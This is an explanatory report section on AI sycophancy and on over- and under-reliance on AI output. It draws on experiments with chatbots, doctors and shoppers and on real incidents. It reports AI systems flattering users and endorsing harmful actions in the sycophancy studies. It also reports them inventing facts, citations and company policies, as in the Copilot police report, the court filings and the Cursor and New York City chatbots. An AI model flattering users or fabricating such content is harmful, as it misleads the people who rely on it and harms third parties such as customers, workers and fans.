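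The ratings are limited as evidence because they come from people who chose to give feedback, apply to whole conversations, and cannot show how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of distorting answers much, so the model was less biased than the raw thumbs-up ratings but offered little protection.

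### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues used experiments to test whether sycophancy changes what people do, which transcripts alone can't show.

They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had ruled against the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

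The endorsements often sounded impartial. In its report on the study, Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings, in points on a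 seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

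Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgments, so an "AI-generated" label is unlikely to protect people from this kind of advice. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, but participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

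The experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved. They included no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The main results are also about what people intended to do, not what they did. Even so, the live chats are fairly strong evidence that whether a chatbot takes the user's side affects how people see their own quarrels.

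### Wanting support and choosing to defer

Someone who describes a quarrel may want comfort rather than an impartial verdict, and a good friend would offer that comfort. In a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's methods and interpretation. In their response, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that any single comparison is imperfect. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, because people often see AI as a neutral source. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more often.

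People may also choose to let someone else decide. Sharma and colleagues do not consider this harmful in itself, and call it distortion only if it leaves people with false beliefs, judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. For example, a manager who lets a chatbot word a routine notice has deferred without losing anything. The researchers acknowledge that the high approval ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

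This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a transcript. The 8% of relationship conversations with potential for distortion probably includes many in which the user knew what they were doing and was happy with the result.

The objection is a good defence of comforting people, but a weaker defence of agreeing with them when they ask for a judgment. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who mistake support for an independent assessment have not chosen support. In the manager's case, the salesperson would also lose a job because of the advice without having agreed to anything. A chatbot could acknowledge that dismissals are hard and then ask whether the salesperson had received a warning, which would comfort the manager without endorsing the decision.

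### How far newer models have improved

Developers reduced some forms of sycophancy in 2026. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic prepared new training data on guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, which had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationships and also improved on other subjects. These are the company's own measurements, and it has since released newer models.

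Older tests may exaggerate progress in reducing sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning in language models, found that leading models now show so little sycophancy on tests of opinion-mirroring and retraction that these tests are no longer informative. But on a test of social sycophancy, with a sample of only ten prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing of a dispute half the time.

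The wording of a question also has a large effect on agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to taking a job, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Changing "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" raised agreement by 4 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 points with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

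This apparent independence depended on the phrasing. When users wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both options were reasonable in every case, so agreeing was not a mistake, and a longer answer might have added reservations. Still, the manager's message has the same form as the wording that increased agreement. Asking for the strongest reasons against the dismissal would be safer than announcing the decision and asking whether it is right.

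Chatbots that know more about their users may agree with them more. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversation from a different user's history also raised it, while long analytical text that revealed nothing about a user lowered it slightly.

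## Reliance: when people act on what the system says

A false, manipulative or flattering answer usually causes harm through a person who acts on it. Reliance is the output's effect on that person's decision. People rely too much when they act on output that is wrong, and too little when they reject output that is right. A measure that prevents one of these mistakes can easily cause more of the other.

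### Automation bias

People tend to follow automated advice and to discount, or never look for, evidence against it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for flaws in software, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

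Suppose the electronics shop uses an AI system to screen warranty claims for fraud. If the system flags an honest customer's claim and an employee refuses to pay, that is an error of commission. If it passes a claim with a forged receipt and the employee pays without looking at the receipt, that is an error of omission. The shop is more likely to get a chance to correct the first error, because the honest customer will probably complain and the forger won't.

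Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that people may follow bad advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. They also cite an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the shop's employees can approve a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to overrule it, some customers will probably lose their refunds because of the form.

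### Doubting, checking and acting

Someone who acts on a wrong answer may have believed it, or may have doubted it and had no time to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one: skepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking; verification, which is the checking itself; and reliance.

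Skepticism, verification and reliance can each occur without the other two. A customer doubts the chatbot's claim that a laptop can run a certain game, doesn't look it up, and buys the tablet they had already chosen. This customer is skeptical but neither verifies the claim nor relies on it. An employee checks ten of the chatbot's answers against the policy file every Friday because the task is on the rota. This employee verifies the answers without doubting them or basing any decision on them. Another customer reads the chatbot's answer that opened laptops can be returned and buys one at once, relying on the answer without doubting or checking it.

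Verification can also fail. A customer who doubts the answer and follows a link to an outdated policy page that supports it becomes more confident of something false.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways doubt can start. The answer may look wrong, for example because it contradicts itself. Or the reader may know that some kinds of content, such as figures, citations or policy terms, are often wrong or have serious consequences. The second kind of doubt seems more useful with language models, since a hallucinated answer can be as fluent and confident as a correct one. But none of the studies in their review varied the kind of content to see whether people check risky material more closely.

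Nearly all of those studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. So they can show that people followed a wrong answer, but often not why. This makes it harder to choose a remedy, because a warning does little to help someone who already doubts the answer but can't check it.

### What a review step removes

Many organisations ask an employee to approve an AI system's answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose the shop's system drafts replies to 1,000 customer questions, and staff review every draft. They accept 95% of the 900 right drafts and 80% of the 100 wrong ones. When they reject a draft, they write their own reply, which is right 70% of the time.

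The staff let 80 wrong drafts through. They also rejected 65 drafts, of which 45 were right and 20 were wrong. Of the replies they wrote instead, 30% were wrong, which added 19.5 errors. That made about 99.5 wrong replies, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the drafts. The staff corrected 14 mistakes but introduced 13.5 new ones by replacing drafts that had been right.

If the staff accepted only 30% of the wrong drafts, about 64.5 replies would be wrong. The table also shows the same staff using a better system, which produces 20 wrong drafts in 1,000.

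| Wrong drafts | Share of wrong drafts accepted | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Wrong replies after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 14 | 13.5 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 30% | 49 | 13.5 | 64.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 2.8 | 14.7 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 30% | 9.8 | 14.7 | 24.9 |

With the better system, review makes things worse even when the staff are alert. They overrule 49 right drafts and get about 15 of those replies wrong, but the system made only 20 mistakes for them to find. Review helps only if people are good at the task themselves and reject wrong answers much more often than right ones. Both requirements become stricter as the system improves.

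### Shoppers and a wrong cargo figure

Experiments suggest that people often accept wrong answers. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in the United States to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery service. In each of five rounds, participants compared two cars and picked the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old.

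In the first four rounds, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and people with the AI tool took about half as long as those with the search engine. The fifth round included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give the car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats folded down. In that round, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

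All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and none of them went back to question the answer. The 24 who chose correctly had all received accurate answers, often because they had worded the question differently.

People who used the AI tool and people who used the search engine rated their results as equally reliable, but the AI group enjoyed the experience much more (an average of 4.41 out of 5, against 3.10). A satisfaction survey would therefore not have revealed the problem. The stakes were low, since participants earned $4 for taking part, and people spending their own money on a car might check more carefully.

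### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help people spot a wrong answer by giving them something to examine. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system whose replies the researchers wrote beforehand. Some replies gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

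| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People who had sources still followed wrong answers about two thirds of the time, and they clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time.

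The differences between rows are more informative than the overall level of agreement with wrong answers, which is probably unusual. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered wrongly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

Explanations also reduced the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question. When Theta's answer was right and came without sources, an explanation cut that share from 71.4% to 28.2%. The effect was about as large when the answer was wrong.

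Some explanations exposed the error by contradicting themselves. One reply put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, even though it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with such explanations. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers who look only for contradictions will miss most errors.

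### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Expertise and training might not be enough to protect people from automation bias. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. The group given suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors did significantly worse than the group given sound suggestions.

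Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures show how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, not what happens in a typical clinic.

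*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes doctors change their minds. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and cites them. The physician judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

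Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. Whether they kept it depended heavily on the citations. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

These are small numbers, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see convincing citations. A physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have been more likely to think the citation supported it. Still, a citation that seems to support a false answer is probably more dangerous than no citation.

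Other medical studies report much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI help corrected lung pathologists' wrong diagnoses in 9.1% of readings and reduced accuracy in 0.6%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts dropped a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

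The rates differ partly because researchers use different denominators. Both pathology studies counted every reading, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Chanda and colleagues' results look mild when counted the same way, because only 23 of 736 decisions (3%) went from right to wrong. But in the 48 decisions where the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, the physician followed CORA 17 times (35%). The 3% is a fair measure of the system's overall harm, but the 35% is a much better guide to what will happen when the system is wrong.

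A chatbot's assessments may hardly influence some doctors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's assessments and the notes of those who did not. This is evidence that physicians in that clinic did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one.

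### Rejecting good output

A doctor can harm a patient as badly by ignoring a correct diagnosis as by accepting a false one. Medical studies suggest that doctors often ignore good advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The scores can't show whether the physicians with access ignored good suggestions or asked the wrong questions.

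Members of the public benefited even less from the models' abilities. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and tested three models, including GPT-4o. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%. People using the models chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. They did no better than participants who used whatever resources they normally would.

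Under-reliance does not fully explain this result. A patient may leave out information that a model gets from reading the full scenario, and may overlook a correct answer given among several others. Even so, the result means that a model's test score is a poor guide to the decisions its users will make.

The CORA experiment gives a clearer measure of under-reliance. In 171 decisions, physicians started out wrong while CORA was right, and in 61 of these they did not adopt its answer. They switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong answer or another wrong one in only 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. Physicians therefore lost more than three times as many right answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance, mainly because CORA was usually right.

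People adjust their reliance when they see a system fail, but perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults how an AI tool handled ten requests to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of those requests. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

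The average bid was 27 cents after one failure in ten tries, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, which could justify lower bids at every failure rate. Even so, they seem to have undervalued the tool more when it had failed once than when it had failed five times.

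Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, respectively, which was not a significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring because language models sometimes fail at simple tasks and succeed at hard ones, so failing at a simple task is not always a good reason to stop using a system.

### Which remedies work

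A remedy for overreliance should make people reject wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. General warnings are popular and easy to add, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study they cite, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of it in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

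A warning that changes behaviour may still be harmful. If a warning made the shop's staff accept 10 percentage points fewer of both right and wrong drafts, they would accept 85% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. With 100 wrong drafts in 1,000, the number of wrong replies would rise from 99.5 to 119.5, because the staff would replace many more good drafts with their own replies, some of which would be wrong.

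Something similar may have happened in a 400-person experiment by Bo and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise. Bo's team tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but in general none made people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants even became more confident after relying on the system badly.

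The evidence for source links is better, though Kim's and Chanda's results seem to conflict. Links made Kim's participants less likely to follow wrong answers, while Chanda's physicians were more likely to follow one if a citation seemed to support it. The results are compatible if the effect of a link depends on what the source says. Kim's sources were real and mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could find that it contradicted Theta. In fact, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta for this reason. A link is much less useful if nobody opens it, or if it leads to a passage that resembles the answer without supporting it. The shop could show the relevant sentence of its policy next to each draft, which would save staff a click and make a mismatch easier to see.

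Spatharioti and colleagues cite research in which phrases that admit uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", also reduced over-reliance, though the results depended on the exact wording. In their second experiment, with 120 people, they coloured the model's figures by the probability the model had assigned them. In the difficult round, 26% of people chose the right car without colours, 53% when low-probability figures were red, and 58% when high-probability figures were also green.

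The improvement came mostly from people who saw red highlighting and asked the tool again. Asking again worked partly because the researchers had set the tool to err only on the first question of that round and to have the correct measurements for later ones. Outside the experiment, a system may repeat its error when asked again. Highlighting also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and a confident error highlighted in green could be worse than one with no colour.

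Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three areas, although there is little other evidence. In the shop example, if staff knew that all 100 wrong drafts were among 300 about warranties, they could review only those. With the original acceptance rates, about 89 replies would be wrong instead of 99.5, and staff would do less than a third of the work.

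Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, presumably because people had their own answer to compare with the system's. It isn't enough by itself, since Chanda's physicians all answered first and still abandoned correct answers. It also takes a lot of staff time, because people have to do the whole task before the system can save them any work.

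Combining remedies may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training considered six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some physicians also received a note on how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers produced by averaging the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who received only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

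The trial can't separate the effect of the note from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is also automated advice, so physicians may have transferred some of their reliance to it. That would be a problem when the three models were wrong, and different models are often wrong about the same questions.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Organisations often respond to worries about wrong output by promising a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the output before it takes effect. To test whether doctors in this role protect patients from the AI's errors, researchers have to compare doctors who use the AI with the AI alone. The studies in which doctors improved with AI instead compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, so they show only that AI can help doctors.

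*AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises two randomised trials that allow a comparison between physicians using AI and AI alone. In one, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses whether it served as a first or a second opinion, but they again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

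In Chanda and colleagues' data, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so physicians who always accepted its answer would have made 92 errors. They actually made 128. Their final answer was right in 31 of the cases where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the cases where it was right. Relying on these physicians to catch CORA's errors therefore made the results worse, much as relying on the shop's staff did with the better system.

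But the experiment used exam questions. A doctor with a real patient can ask about symptoms, order a test or call a colleague, and may know things that nobody told the system. The shop's staff might remember that the manager changed the returns policy that morning. A reviewer with independent information is much more likely to catch an error than one who only rereads the output.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. A pharmacist who introduces ten trivial mistakes but stops one fatal dose does more good than harm. This is a good argument for human review, but only if reviewers are especially good at catching dangerous errors. The trial of 44 physicians gives some reason to doubt that they are, because the planted errors were clinically significant and the physicians who received them still did worse.

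Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check the system's output. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower a few months after they started using it. One study isn't enough to show how common this is, but a reviewer who rarely does the task alone gets little practice.

Human review is therefore not a sufficient safeguard in general, though a particular reviewer may be a good one. Organisations can test how well their own staff catch errors. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an employer periodically checks whether people rely too much on AI. The shop could mix 50 drafts it knows to be wrong with several hundred it knows to be right, and count how many of each the staff reject. It should also check the replies they write instead, since catching a wrong draft helps the customer only if the replacement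 is right.

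## Cases in which staff and customers acted on false output

Experiments can measure how often people follow a wrong answer, but they end before anyone gets hurt. In real cases, the answer often reaches people other than the one who asked for it, and it can harm people who never used the AI system.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. Birmingham's safety advisory group had barred them on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's written risk report cited an earlier UK match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

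The government asked the police inspectorate to examine the advice. The inspectorate received about 200 documents from the force, the city council and others, and gave its first findings in a January 2026 letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. An interviewee had told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In a passage that Commsrisk quotes, the interviewee called the error "an AI hallucination".

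Someone in the police read Copilot's false result, and that person or a colleague put it in the risk report. The advisory group barred the supporters from the match partly because of that report. No one checked the result against the football clubs' past fixtures, which are public, though this would have taken a few minutes. The advisory group was in a worse position to catch the error because it was reading a police document and had little reason to suspect a chatbot.

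The force then struggled to explain where the sentence had come from. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told members of Parliament (MPs) that the error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that he had also denied it to the inspectors. On 14 January Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct the record and apologise. If the force had noted the source beside the claim, it would probably not have given Parliament the wrong explanation.

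It is hard to say how much the invented match mattered. It was one of eight inaccuracies the inspectorate found in the force's advice. According to The National (2026), the others included an overstated number of Dutch police at a previous Maccabi match in Amsterdam and claims that the fans were linked to the Israeli army. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that MPs on the Home Affairs Committee later found that Copilot had led to further inaccurate evidence. But the committee also concluded that Birmingham councillors had a "disproportionate opportunity to exert influence" (The Independent, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*).

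The supporters might therefore have been barred even if nobody had used Copilot. But according to the report on the UK Parliament website, a senior officer told the committee that excluding away fans was "rare", so the force needed strong evidence. An earlier match in Britain would have been unusually relevant, and the hallucination seems to have been a contributing cause. The affair forced Guildford out, and in late August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) wrote to the committee about its investigation of Guildford, officers and staff.

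### References that did not exist

Consultants and lawyers have also passed on references to sources that do not exist. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a review of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists one such case, a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed its computer system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations.

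After the Australian government published a report by Deloitte in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The responsible department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

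The review's conclusions may hold without the false references, and no decision about a welfare recipient is known to have depended on those references. The harm was mainly to public finances and to trust in the review. But references are supposed to show how a writer reached a conclusion, so if the conclusions remain after the references are removed, readers can reasonably ask what supported them.

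Either Deloitte or the department could have caught the problem by looking up the references. If a tenth of a report's references are invented, a buyer who looks up 10 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake. Looking up 20 raises the chance to about 88%.

Courts have an advantage in catching false output because the other side usually has a lawyer with a motive to check for it. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that it also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller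 Flexner, pointed out the errors. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge and enclosed a list of the errors.

Sullivan & Cromwell already had the safeguards that organisations usually promise after such an event. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* notes that the firm's apology mentioned comprehensive policies and training requirements. The firm also had a standard review process, which failed to detect the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. A reviewer can read a motion closely, judge the argument sound and still miss a misquotation of the Bankruptcy Code that supports it. The reviewer can find the error only by comparing the quotation with the Code, which every bankruptcy lawyer has.

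This check was more important because part of the motion asked for relief *ex parte*, meaning before the judge has heard the other side. A lawyer filing such a motion can't count on an opponent to find the mistakes in time. After the errors came to light, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed all its filings in the case again and found no other errors that it attributed to AI.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California insurance case, a lawyer for the policyholder used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who used the material in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist.

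The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle disputes over evidence. Wilner found the cited authorities persuasive enough to look up, but could not find them. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. The firms had to pay about $31,000. The lawyers who received the outline had more excuse than the one who sent it, because people normally expect a colleague's citations to be real, but the recipients did sign the brief.

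Courts have also imposed penalties that affect a lawyer's clients. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge therefore barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs, who had presumably never seen the AI system's output, and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

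Some lawyers try to check a citation by asking the system that supplied it, which is not an independent check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the first cases of this kind, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had supplied was real and received a false confirmation.

Specialised legal research tools can mislead people more subtly. They search real court decisions before answering, so a lawyer may assume that the tool has already checked its citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Newer versions may do better, but lawyers still have to read the cited decisions.

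### Customers with nobody else to ask

Lawyers can look up a case in a law report, but customers have no comparable source for checking a company's own rules, because the company both makes the rules and provides the chatbot that answers questions about them. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada and a smaller one at Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, both began with a chatbot's false statement about company rules.

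In April 2025, Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between computers. When one of them asked for help, an AI support agent called Sam replied by email that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. Users discussed the reply online, and several announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, said that people could use Cursor on several machines, and explained that a change meant to improve security had probably caused the logouts. The company also began labelling AI replies in its email support.

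The false policy spread because the person who had asked about it posted the answer. Customers had little chance of catching the error because the invented rule explained what they had just seen. Unusually, much of the harm fell on the deployer, Cursor, which lost customers over a rule it had never made. Cursor could have stopped its support system from announcing any restriction that wasn't on a list of its actual policies.

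New York City's chatbot for business owners gave answers that could have hurt people outside the conversation. Journalists at the news organisation The Markup tested it in 2024 and were told that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. If a café owner had followed the advice about tips, staff who had never seen the chatbot would have lost money and could hardly have traced the loss to it.

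The Markup's tests did not identify a business owner who had acted on these answers, so under the OECD's definitions the tests show a hazard, not an incident. The city's own departments had the correct rules, and the city could have run the same tests before launch. It relied partly on warnings that the answers might be wrong, which were poorly suited to a service meant to tell people what the rules were.

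### A cargo that was not there

In spring 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in waters near the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was false, and an analyst had prepared it with the help of AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises the story, which CNN based on four anonymous sources.

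*AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) reports that the analyst worked for a special operations command. Military aircraft had already deployed by the time the error was discovered. One of CNN's unnamed sources said that the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, but boarding a nuclear power's ship over an imaginary cargo would plainly have been dangerous. No one had confirmed the cargo from a separate source before the forces moved.

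Walker writes that the AI wrongly informed the analyst, while The Straits Times reports that the analyst mistakenly identified the cargo. Both accounts can be true, but readers may blame the AI after reading the first and the analyst after reading the second.

### The strike on a school in Minab

That disagreement over blame is much more serious in the case of Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. Two cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts differ somewhat.

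US planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public account of what went wrong inside the military therefore depends heavily on unnamed officials and Palantir's own statements.

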